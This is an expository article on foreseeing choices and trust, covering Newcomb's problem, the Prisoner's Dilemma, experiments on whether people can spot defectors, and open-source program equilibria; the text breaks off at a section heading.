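# Whether agents can foresee their own and others' choices, and what this means for trust

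## What it means to foresee a choice

To foresee a choice is to form a belief, before an agent acts, about which option the agent will take. The agent may be another person or oneself. A shopkeeper who gives credit expects her customers to pay later, and someone who pays on Sunday for a gym class on Tuesday expects that he will go. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study how people form such beliefs, how often the beliefs are true, and how much cooperation they make possible.

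A simple loan shows how predictions, intentions, decisions and promises differ. On Monday Ana lends her colleague Ben $200 because she expects him to repay her on Friday. Her expectation is a prediction. It rests on evidence (Ben repaid the last two loans, and payday is Thursday), anyone else with the same evidence could make it, and it will prove true or false on Friday. Ben has an intention: he plans to repay. If he keeps the money, Ana's prediction was false, whereas Ben has abandoned his intention or failed to carry it out. Ben makes a decision when he settles whether to repay. He may have decided on Monday, and he may have to decide again on Friday, when he has the cash in his hand and another use for it in mind. A promise is an act directed at another person. If Ben promised to repay, he gave Ana a claim on him that remains even if he changes his mind and no longer intends to repay.

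Promising to repay a debt, intending to repay it and predicting that it will be repaid don't always go together. Ben can promise without intending to pay. He can also promise and sincerely intend to pay, yet predict from his own record with money that he probably won't. And Ana can be confident that Ben will repay her, even though he has promised nothing and hasn't yet thought about it, because she has watched him settle every debt for ten years.

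Predictions come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1; as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, theorists of expected utility often read probabilities in this way. If Ana's credence in repayment is 0.95, she should expect loans like this one to cost her $10 each on average. Her evidence concerns Ben's disposition, meaning a settled tendency to choose in a certain way when a certain situation arises. Ben can have a credence about the same thing, and then he is engaged in self-prediction: a forecast of his own choice, as distinct from his intention or decision. (Philosophers dispute whether he can hold such a credence about a choice he is still making. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, held that someone still deliberating is at any rate not yet sure what he will do.)

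A prediction about your own choice can help bring about what it forecasts, unlike a prediction about someone else that you keep to yourself. Suppose Ben has a rule of always repaying on the due date, and one Friday he breaks it. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that such a breach raises both an observer's and the agent's own estimate of how likely the agent is to do it again. It also raises the actual chance, partly because the agent's lower opinion of himself may discourage him from making the effort.

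### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the loan example, Ana moves first and Ben responds. Foresight is harder to use when two people choose at the same time. Suppose two strangers each own an item worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other. Each must either post the item to the other or keep it, without knowing what the other does, and they will never deal with each other again. Posting is cooperating and keeping is defecting. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

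| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is one-shot because no later round lets either player reward or punish the other. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 rather than 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 rather than 0. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (3), reward (2), punishment (1) and sucker (0). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dilemma depends only on their order. Their sizes also matter once probabilities are involved.

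The prisoner's dilemma grew out of an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in early 1950, in which two of their colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

Foresight doesn't seem to help these strangers, because each does best by keeping the item, however accurately they predict the other's move. That could change only if the two choices are linked, either because one player responds to a prediction about the other or because the two think alike. Philosophers have been arguing about whether such a link gives anyone a reason to cooperate, mostly by discussing a different puzzle.

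### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and it reached Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts. Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The player knows all this.

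| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either column, so it dominates taking one, just as defection dominates cooperation. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes to be expected given the news that one has performed it. Write *a* for the player's credence that the predictor is right if he takes one box, and *d* for his credence that the predictor is right if he takes both. Then:

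- one box is worth *a* × $1,000,000;
- both boxes are worth (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking one box has the higher expected value when *a* + *d* − 1 exceeds 0.001, which means the average of *a* and *d* exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right nine times in ten whichever choice is made, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. If *a* and *d* are both exactly 0.5005, each option is worth $500,500. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general rule that the average must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. He remarked that this is not a high standard, and with these prizes a predictor barely better than a coin toss would meet it.

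Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about. The money is already in place, so the player's choice doesn't affect the probability, *q*, that the million is there. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This difference doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so causal decision theorists take both boxes however accurate the predictor is, even if it is certain to be right.

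Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. This is a mistake because studying affects whether he passes. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act makes no difference to which state of the world obtains, and the two camps disagree about what counts as making a difference. Causal theorists count only causal influence, while evidential theorists think it is enough that the act is evidence about the state.

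Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are convinced by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand", which holds the past fixed. English does allow the past to vary in such sentences. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. It is natural to say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper grants that two-boxers may stipulate the reading they want, so the disagreement isn't really about English.

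Lewis's title is a taunt aimed at two-boxers: if they are so clever, why aren't they rich? They reply that they never had a choice about the million, because the box was already empty when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved the riches for people disposed to be irrational. Lewis wanted one-boxers to concede at least that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he found that they need not. If a predictor convincingly announced a million for whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards, the announcement would make that choice rational by those standards, so the policy would contradict itself. He called the result a standoff. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

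The two sides disagree less about what to do beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can agree that someone who expects to meet such a predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because that disposition causes the favourable prediction. They still maintain that the act of taking one box is irrational. On their view, a good disposition can lead to a bad act, and anyone who wants to be predictable for the sake of the rewards has to accept that or deny it.

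### Why the two puzzles share a structure

In a 1979 paper, Lewis recasts the Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems, one for each player. In his version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or decline it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines. He argues that the prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come first, provided the player cannot affect it. The problem doesn't even require an actual prediction, only some process that could ground one. The best such process is a replica of the player facing a replica of the choice. The most readily available replica, though usually a rough one, is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament.

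The example of the strangers with their parcels fits this exactly. Keeping one's own item is worth 1 and receiving the other's is worth 2, so *r* is one half and the threshold is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. An evidential decision theorist posts the item if, on average over his two options, he is more than 75 per cent confident that the other will choose as he does. This threshold is much higher than 0.5005. A causal decision theorist keeps the item even against a twin.

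Critics have objected that the players' information differs between the two problems. A player who is almost certain that the other will match him effectively faces two outcomes, both posting or both keeping, and may no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems a fair objection for perfect twins. It is weaker when the players are only moderately similar, because all four outcomes are still realistic possibilities and the two theories still conflict.

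*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2004) uses Lewis's mapping between the two problems to argue for taking one box when Newcomb's problem recurs indefinitely often and both boxes when it arises once. Repetition changes the verdict for a more ordinary reason, which is that a choice in one round can affect how the other party behaves in later rounds. That matters even to someone who rejects evidential reasoning.

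### How to measure accuracy

So far "accuracy" has meant the player's credence. We have to estimate a real predictor's accuracy from its record, and a single percentage can be badly misleading. Suppose Ana's firm lends to 100 people, and 90 repay and 10 default, so the base rates are 90% and 10%. Carl predicts that everyone will repay. Dora looks into each case and correctly identifies 72 of the 90 repayers and 8 of the 10 defaulters.

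| | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 90% | 80% |
| Recognition rate (*a*) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0 | 0.8 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Correlation | undefined | 0.41 |

Carl has the better overall score, but he expects every borrower to repay. Judging a predictor therefore requires two rates. The recognition rate is the share of actual cooperators (here, repayers) whom the predictor expects to cooperate, and the detection rate is the share of actual defectors whom the predictor expects to defect. Carl's recognition rate is perfect, and his detection rate is zero.

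AUC ("area under the curve") combines them. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a predictor who answers only yes or no, it is the average of *a* and *d*. Lewis's threshold uses the same average, but his concerns the agent's credences, while AUC summarises a record, which is at most evidence for those credences. Applying Carl's method to Newcomb's boxes shows the connection. If 90 per cent of players take one box, a predictor who always forecasts one box is right 90 per cent of the time, but the million is there for everybody, so even an evidential decision theorist takes both.

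AUC applies to graded forecasts too, but it depends only on their order. A lender whose credence in repayment was 0.99 for every repayer and 0.98 for every defaulter would have an AUC of 1, even though her credences for the defaulters would be far too high.

Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Carl's correlation is undefined because his forecasts never vary. Unlike *a*, *d* and AUC, correlation changes with the base rates even when the predictor's skill at sorting people stays the same. If half the borrowers defaulted and Dora kept her two rates of 0.8, her correlation would rise from 0.41 to 0.6. Her warnings would also be more useful. Among the original 100 borrowers, she expects 26 to default and only 8 of them do, so a firm that acted on her advice would turn away 18 people who would have paid.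 If half the borrowers defaulted, 40 of her 50 warnings would be right.

### Reliance and trust

A good record justifies reliance, which is acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way, as Ana relies on her alarm clock. To trust is to rely on another while also regarding them as answerable to you, so that their failure can be a betrayal. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be answerable in that way. The contrast between reliance and trust owes much to Annette Baier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought disappointment was the fitting response when someone we merely relied on fails to act. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* adds that she also distinguished being let down from being betrayed, a distinction most later writers ignore.

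## Why cooperation can pay when others can predict it

As long as neither stranger's move depends on what the other is like, each does best by keeping the item in their parcel. Suppose one of them is a conditional cooperator, a player who cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate. She talks to her partner, predicts what he will do, and posts her item only if she thinks he will post his. If she can tell what sort of person he is, he ends up with an item worth 2 to him if he is the sort who posts, and with his own item, worth 1 to him, if he is the sort who keeps.

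In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a defence of morality on the advantages of being predictably cooperative. He compared two dispositions a self-interested person might have. A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the option that is best for him given what others do, so he defects in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Against a partner whose choice is already fixed, the straightforward maximiser does at least as well. But Gauthier argued that when partners can choose whom to cooperate with, they offer constrained maximisers opportunities that they refuse to straightforward ones. He described people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

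Gauthier's constrained maximiser arrives at her disposition to cooperate by reasoning. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), thought that such a disposition comes mainly from emotions. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating doesn't cheat even when he could get away with it, and the same feelings show in his face and voice. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, credit the idea jointly to Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer. They summarise it as saying that sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous even when it isn't in their interest, and produce outward signs of cooperative intent that are reliable because they are hard to fake. An honest person then loses money whenever she passes up a chance to cheat unnoticed, but can earn it back from partners who seek her out.

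Gauthier and Frank recommend being disposed to cooperate before meeting a partner. Whether it is still rational to act on that disposition after the partner has moved is a separate dispute. Their case depends on how well people can tell whether others will cooperate.

### How accurate the prediction must be

Suppose your partner is a conditional cooperator. If you are going to cooperate, she recognises this with probability *a* and cooperates too; otherwise she mistakes you for a defector and defects. If you are going to defect, she detects this with probability *d* and defects; otherwise she cooperates and you exploit her. With the payoffs temptation (*T*), reward (*R*), punishment (*P*) and sucker (*S*):

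- cooperating is worth *aR* + (1 − *a*)*S*;
- defecting is worth *dP* + (1 − *d*)*T*.

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when *a*(*R* − *S*) + *d*(*T* − *P*) > *T* − *S*. Here *R* − *S* is what a cooperator gains if his partner recognises him, *T* − *P* is what a defector loses if she detects him, and *T* − *S* is how much more a defector would get than a cooperator if she misjudged everyone.

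With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the condition becomes 2*a* + 2*d* > 3, so *a* + *d* must exceed 1.5. If the two rates are equal, each must exceed 0.75. Dora, whose rates in judging borrowers were both 0.8, would meet the condition. Against a partner with her skill, a cooperator earns 1.6 on average and a defector 1.4. Carl, who expects everybody to cooperate, has rates of 1 and 0, so a cooperator earns 2 from a partner like him and a defector earns 3.

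The condition is simpler in games where a player who cooperates gives up *c* to provide the other player with a benefit *b*. Cooperating is then the better choice when *a* + *d* − 1 > *c*/*b*. The left side is how often your partner cooperates with cooperators (*a*) minus how often she cooperates with defectors (1 − *d*). This difference is 0 if she guesses and 1 if she judges perfectly. Posting a parcel takes 1 from the sender and gives the recipient 2, so the difference must exceed 0.5.

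This is Lewis's threshold of 75 per cent again. Here, causal decision theorists can accept it as a reason to acquire a cooperative disposition, as long as that disposition causes the outward signs that partners respond to.

Whether it pays to be a conditional cooperator depends on how common conditional cooperators are. Suppose everyone is either a conditional cooperator or a plain defector, and conditional cooperators identify both types with 80 per cent accuracy. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, conditional cooperators average 1.8 against each other and 0.8 against defectors. Defectors average 1.4 against conditional cooperators and 1 against each other. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more overall if they make up more than a third of the population. At 75 per cent accuracy, they need to make up more than half. In Gauthier's own calculation, the case for constrained maximisation likewise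 depends on both how translucent people are and how many constrained maximisers there are.

### Players who think their plans will show

People cooperate even in anonymous games played over computers, where they can't see each other. Game theorists usually treat players as opaque, meaning that if one player switches to a different move, the others carry on as before. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) explain the cooperation by treating players as translucent, meaning that they think others might detect a switch. Such a player believes that if he decides to defect after all, his partner may sense his guilt and defect too.

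Capraro and Halpern consider someone who intends to cooperate and believes that his partner will cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switches to defection, she will notice with probability α and defect in response. If he sticks to his plan, he expects β*b* − *c*. If he switches, he saves *c*, but the chance that she cooperates falls to (1 − α)β, so he expects (1 − α)β*b*. In the full version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2018) prove that cooperating is rational for him if and only if αβ*b* ≥ *c*. For the parcels, αβ must be at least 0.5. A man who is 80 per cent sure that his partner intends to post her item must therefore believe there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance that she would notice if he switched. If he is less than 50 per cent sure of her, he should keep his item even if he is certain she would notice.

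The rule restates the accuracy condition from the player's point of view. The partner Capraro and Halpern describe cooperates with probability β if the player cooperates and (1 − α)β if he defects. The difference is αβ, which must be at least *c*/*b* for cooperation to pay. However, α and β are now the player's beliefs, and Capraro and Halpern stress that it doesn't matter what his partner would actually do.

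Capraro and Halpern suggest that people form such beliefs in everyday life, where others often do find out about changes of plan, and bring them into anonymous laboratory games, where they are arguably out of place. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and people thought their disgust was more apparent than it was. They also cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous or less likely to litter, perhaps because the eyes made them feel more visible.

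Their account fits several known patterns. People cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. In public goods games, where each player can pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out, people contribute more when the return is higher and when there are more players. Capraro and Halpern argue that most rival theories fail to predict all the patterns they list. But their model starts with a player who already intends to cooperate, so it does more to explain why he keeps that intention than why he has it. To explain the intention, they rely on experiments by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait.

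If Capraro and Halpern are right, people could go on cooperating even if nobody could tell what anyone else would do, as long as they didn't find this out. Gauthier's and Frank's accounts, by contrast, require that people can actually recognize who will cooperate.

### Defectors who look like cooperators

If people cooperate with those who look cooperative, a defector can gain by looking cooperative, for example by faking a "greenbeard", the biologists' term for a visible mark by which cooperators find each other. The population of conditional cooperators above is quite vulnerable to this. Suppose defectors get better at looking cooperative, so that the rate at which they are detected falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while the rate at which conditional cooperators recognize each other stays at 0.8. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator now earns 1.8, as much as another conditional cooperator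 would. Defectors also earn more against each other than conditional cooperators earn against defectors, so they do better in any mixed population.

Frank argues that the signs are hard to fake because they come from real emotions. An actor can smile on purpose, but he can't easily blush or keep guilt out of his voice. Manson and colleagues report the objection that if signalling is merely harder for defectors, a mutation that lets them signal as easily as cooperators will eventually spread. They also cite theoretical work in which unconditional defectors can invade even a population whose members feel guilt and can predict one another.

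One reply is that deceivers and those they deceive may be in an arms race, with each side adapting to the other and no permanent solution. Manson and colleagues note that such a race could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. Similarly, Frank argued that when nearly everyone is honest, checking up on people is a waste of effort, so cheats prosper. As cheats multiply, checking becomes worthwhile and they lose their advantage. Frank therefore expected a stable mixture of honest people and cheats, which seems more realistic than either group taking over.

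Other theorists explain cooperation between strangers without assuming that people can recognize who will cooperate. Human groups with cooperative customs may have outcompeted other groups. Or we may have evolved to treat even one-off encounters as though they could be repeated, because our ancestors often met the same people again. If either explanation is right, people would cooperate in one-shot games even if they were very bad at spotting defectors. Such cooperation is therefore weak evidence for Gauthier's and Frank's mechanism, and researchers have had to measure directly how well people predict each other's choices.

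### Predicting a stranger after a conversation

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment in 1993. *We can see inside*, by Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, describes its design. Ninety-nine participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma for $3, $2, $1 or $0. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each participant then played with the other two members of the group and predicted their choices, giving 198 predictions.

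Frank and his colleagues found that participants' predictions were more accurate than chance, by 11 percentage points according to Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven's *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012). "Chance" here is the score of someone who predicts cooperation as often as the participants did, but at random. Belot and colleagues object to this benchmark because, when most people cooperate, a forecaster can beat it by predicting cooperation every time. They say the participants did no better than such a forecaster would have.

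Carl forecast repayment in the same way, and his gap is 0. The participants' predictions carried some information, with a gap above 0, because they were more accurate than random guesses that predicted cooperation equally often. If *q* is the share of players who cooperate, the excess over random guessing equals 2*q*(1 − *q*) times the gap, so an excess of 11 points means a gap of at least 0.22. With these payoffs, cooperation pays only with a gap of at least 0.5, which the participants would have reached only if more than 87 per cent or fewer than 13 per cent of players had cooperated.

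Sparks and colleagues tried to extend the experiment but at first could not reproduce it. In their pilot, students talked for 25 minutes in groups of three or four and then predicted no better than chance. They wondered whether small changes in method explained the failure, so they ran a closer replication and then a third study in which players learned each other's decisions. They combined these three studies with the original experiment and two others, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed and colleagues (2012), for a total of 1,368 predictions.

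The odds ratio measures how accurate the predictions are. It is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the odds that she predicts it when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions do not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

| | Conversation | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | pairs, 10 minutes | 394 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
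| Pilot | groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 168 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Second study | groups of 3, 30 minutes | 167 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Third study | groups of 2 or 3, 10–20 minutes | 283 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
| All six studies | | 1,368 | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

Sparks and colleagues conclude that people can "see inside" one another. The pooled result does support some ability to predict, but far less than conditional cooperation requires. If the two rates are equal, the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to about 60 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.19. Unequal rates with the same odds ratio give a smaller gap. Even the top of the pooled interval, 3.57, corresponds to only 65 per cent accuracy, whereas the required 75 per cent corresponds to an odds ratio of 9. In the second and third studies the payoffs were 4, 2.25, 1.5 and 0, which raises the requirement to 84 per cent.

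The six results behind the average also vary widely, and by the usual statistical measure, 79 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling noise. Sparks and colleagues point out that the pilot had the largest groups, and Frank and his colleagues had also expected people to predict better in small groups. Prior acquaintance doesn't explain the successes. Brosig's few acquainted players predicted each other perfectly, but those in the pilot did no better than chance, and removing acquaintances from either study barely changed its result. The figures leave out players who openly said they would defect. Their partners believed them in every known case, so including them would raise the accuracy.

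Manson and colleagues recruited 105 students for a study of "small talk", had them talk for ten minutes in groups of three same-sex strangers, and only then told them about the game. Each student received $3 to keep or transfer to a partner, who would get double. The possible payoffs were $9, $6, $3 and $0, so the gap needed for cooperation to pay was again 0.5. The students cooperated 66 per cent of the time and earned $1 for each correct guess about what the others had done. Of 206 guesses about how a partner had treated the guesser, 109 were right. Random guessing at the same rates would have averaged 108.1 correct guesses.

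This result may be flawed because the students chose first and guessed afterwards, and 87 per cent of their guesses matched what they had just done to that partner. Someone who has kept the money may prefer to think that the other person kept it too. But people who only watched the conversations on video had no choice of their own to justify and hardly did better. Viewers who didn't know about the game beforehand made 228 correct guesses out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance, and those who did know made 213 out of 411, against 206.6. Neither result was statistically significant. The uninformed viewers did predict players of the opposite sex better than chance, but Manson and colleagues found this only by searching the data afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

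David DeSteno and colleagues had previously linked four behaviours (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands) to selfish play. In Manson and colleagues' data, these possible cues also failed to predict either defection or anyone's guesses about it. In one analysis that took account of the guessers' own choices, students expected *more* cooperation from partners who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits such as manipulativeness, so these partners may have successfully mimicked cooperators.

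Players who know about the game in advance can make promises, so their partners have to spot liars. Manson and colleagues think this is a different skill from spotting defectors. Sparks and colleagues think announcing the game makes for a better test, because it gives defectors a reason to deceive and because people often negotiate cooperation openly. The experiments suggest that strangers learn more about each other by discussing the upcoming choice than by forming general impressions of character. This gives some support to Frank's argument, which requires honest people to be recognizable when it matters, but it doesn't show that a cooperative disposition is visible in any conversation.

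### Predicting contestants on television

Game shows offer larger stakes than a laboratory can. Belot and colleagues used a Dutch show in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it; if only one grabbed, that player took everything; if both grabbed, they got nothing. They showed episodes to 169 observers, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of the probability that each player would share.

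The observers correctly guessed that 43 per cent of players across the whole series shared. Yet their average estimate for the players they watched was 52 per cent, so they apparently found those individuals a bit more trustworthy than players in general. Their estimates were 7 percentage points higher for players who went on to share than for players who grabbed. If a conditional cooperator shared with a probability equal to her estimate, her gap would be 0.07. When Belot and colleagues rounded the estimates to yes or no, only 52 per cent were right.

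The observers missed much of the available information. Of the players who volunteered a promise to share, 73 per cent kept it, whereas 28 per cent of those who made no promise shared. A voluntary promise therefore justified raising an estimate by more than 40 percentage points, but the observers raised theirs by about 5. They also couldn't tell which voluntary promises were lies.

Observers predicted better when the presenter unexpectedly asked a player what he intended to do. Almost everyone said they would share, but only 26 per cent did. After hearing the answer, observers raised their estimates of the chance of sharing by 10 points for players who were telling the truth and lowered them by 4 for players who were lying. A surprise question may leave less time to prepare a convincing lie. However, this result depends on only 35 estimates for truthful players, of whom there were a handful.

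The finalists don't seem to have predicted each other's choices either. If they had shared only when they expected the other player to share, and had judged this well, sharers would have tended to face other sharers. But both players shared in 19 per cent of episodes, compared with about 18 per cent if they had chosen independently.

The British show *Golden Balls* ended with the same game, in which the choices were called "split" and "steal" and the prize averaged more than £13,000. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) studied 430 contestants. Of these, 46 per cent stole, although nearly all had told their opponent that they meant to split. The researchers asked 615 viewers to each watch 20 of the final conversations and estimate the probability of stealing, with a $5 bonus at stake. They also trained an algorithm on the facial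 expressions, voices, words, age and sex of 302 contestants and the size of the prize, then tested it on the other 128.

Viewers were right 53.5 per cent of the time (AUC 0.53), compared with 65.6 per cent for the algorithm (AUC 0.71). Viewers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their actual scores. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) reported an AUC of 0.54 for viewers who received no feedback, 0.52 for viewers who learned the right answer after each guess, and 0.49 for viewers who watched without sound. So feedback after each guess didn't help, and whatever viewers did pick up came from what they heard.

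Is this accurate enough to make splitting pay? On this show temptation is worth the whole prize, reward half of it, and punishment and sucker nothing. The accuracy condition becomes 0.5*a* + *d* > 1, or two thirds if the rates are equal. This is easier to meet than 75 per cent, because a player who splits against a stealer loses nothing that stealing would have won him. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report how often each kind of error occurred, and with a stealing rate of 46 per cent these errors imply the following approximate rates:

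| | Viewers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate (*a*) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.5*a* + *d* (must exceed 1) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Average winnings from splitting | 30% of prize | 32% of prize |
| Average winnings from stealing | 54% of prize | 32% of prize |

The last two rows assume an opponent who splits only with people she expects to split. If she judges as well as the average viewer, a contestant would do much better by stealing. If she has the algorithm's advice, a contestant would do almost exactly as well by splitting as by stealing, and a small difference in the stealing rate among the 128 test contestants could make either choice better.

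A more suspicious opponent could meet the condition for splitting to pay. Rearranged, the condition is *a* > 2(1 − *d*), so she must be more than twice as likely to split with a splitter as with a stealer. She could achieve this by splitting only with the contestants who look least likely to steal. When the algorithm rated someone very unlikely to steal, it was right 79 per cent of the time, which makes splitters about 3.2 times as likely as stealers to receive that rating. Splitting would pay against an opponent who relied on those ratings alone, although splitters without the rating would win nothing. The viewers' judgement wasn't good enough for this strategy. When they put the chance of stealing below 30 per cent, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, and splitters were just 1.2 times as likely as stealers to receive such a low estimate.

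People can predict more accurately with the algorithm's advice if they get it early. In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some viewers which contestants the algorithm had flagged as very likely or very unlikely to steal. For contestants flagged as likely to steal, viewers without the flags were right 41 per cent of the time, and viewers who saw the flag before the video were right 61 per cent of the time. Viewers who saw it after the video were right just 47 per cent of the time, apparently because they had already made up their minds.

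Even the algorithm's figures may exaggerate the incentive to be cooperative. The algorithm relied partly on age and the size of the prize, and older contestants were less likely to steal. If a young man resolves to become a splitter, an opponent who judges by age will still distrust him. His incentive to change depends on how much the change would affect the way others treat him, and this effect can be much smaller than the gap in how splitters and stealers are treated across all contestants. An evidential decision theorist who knows his own age should make the same correction by using the rates for people of that age.

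Low accuracy can still support cooperation when the helper gives up little compared with what the recipient gains. The gap only has to exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. With the pooled gap of 0.19 from the face-to-face experiments, cooperation is worthwhile if the helper loses less than about a fifth of what the recipient gains. With the *Golden Balls* viewers' gap of 0.06, the limit would be about a seventeenth. Giving directions to a conditional cooperator could meet either standard, but sending her a parcel worth half as much to you as to her meets neither.

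## Programs that read each other before choosing

Viewers of *Golden Balls* had to judge a contestant's plans from her face and words, and they did little better than guessing. Suppose the two strangers with parcels could read each other's plans directly. Each submits a computer program that takes the text of the other's program as input, then posts or keeps the item for its author. According to Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Moshe Tennenholtz proposed games of this kind in 2004 and showed that they allow cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

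A player who submits a different program changes what the other program reads and may change its move, so defection no longer dominates. This influence is causal, so causal decision theorists can accept the reasoning as readily as evidential ones. Players also can't back out later, because they make no further choices after submitting their programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, adds that the "programs" needn't be software. They could be company bylaws or a constitution, provided each side can inspect the other's.

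Transparency adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both programs keep the item whatever they read, neither player can gain by rewriting their own program, because the other program would still keep its item.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution was a program, which later writers call CliqueBot, that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the texts match character for character and otherwise defects. If both strangers submit CliqueBot, both send their items and each gets 2. If one of them submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects against it, so he gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot.

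CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it is very bad at recognizing suitable partners. Suppose Ana and Ben each write a CliqueBot, but Ana calls the other program "opponent" in her code and Ben calls it "other". Their programs follow the same rule, but the texts differ, so both defect. An extra space would have the same effect. The players can cooperate only if they agree beforehand on every character.

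Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". They also describe Tennenholtz's more general "folk theorem", by which program equilibria can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold her down to. In the parcels example, that means more than 1 each. Ana's program might always post while Ben's posts only 60 per cent of the time, so that she averages 1.2 and he averages 2.4. Programs that punish any departure from this arrangement would keep it stable. So reading each other's code doesn't determine how the players will divide the gains from cooperation.

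### Proving that the other program cooperates

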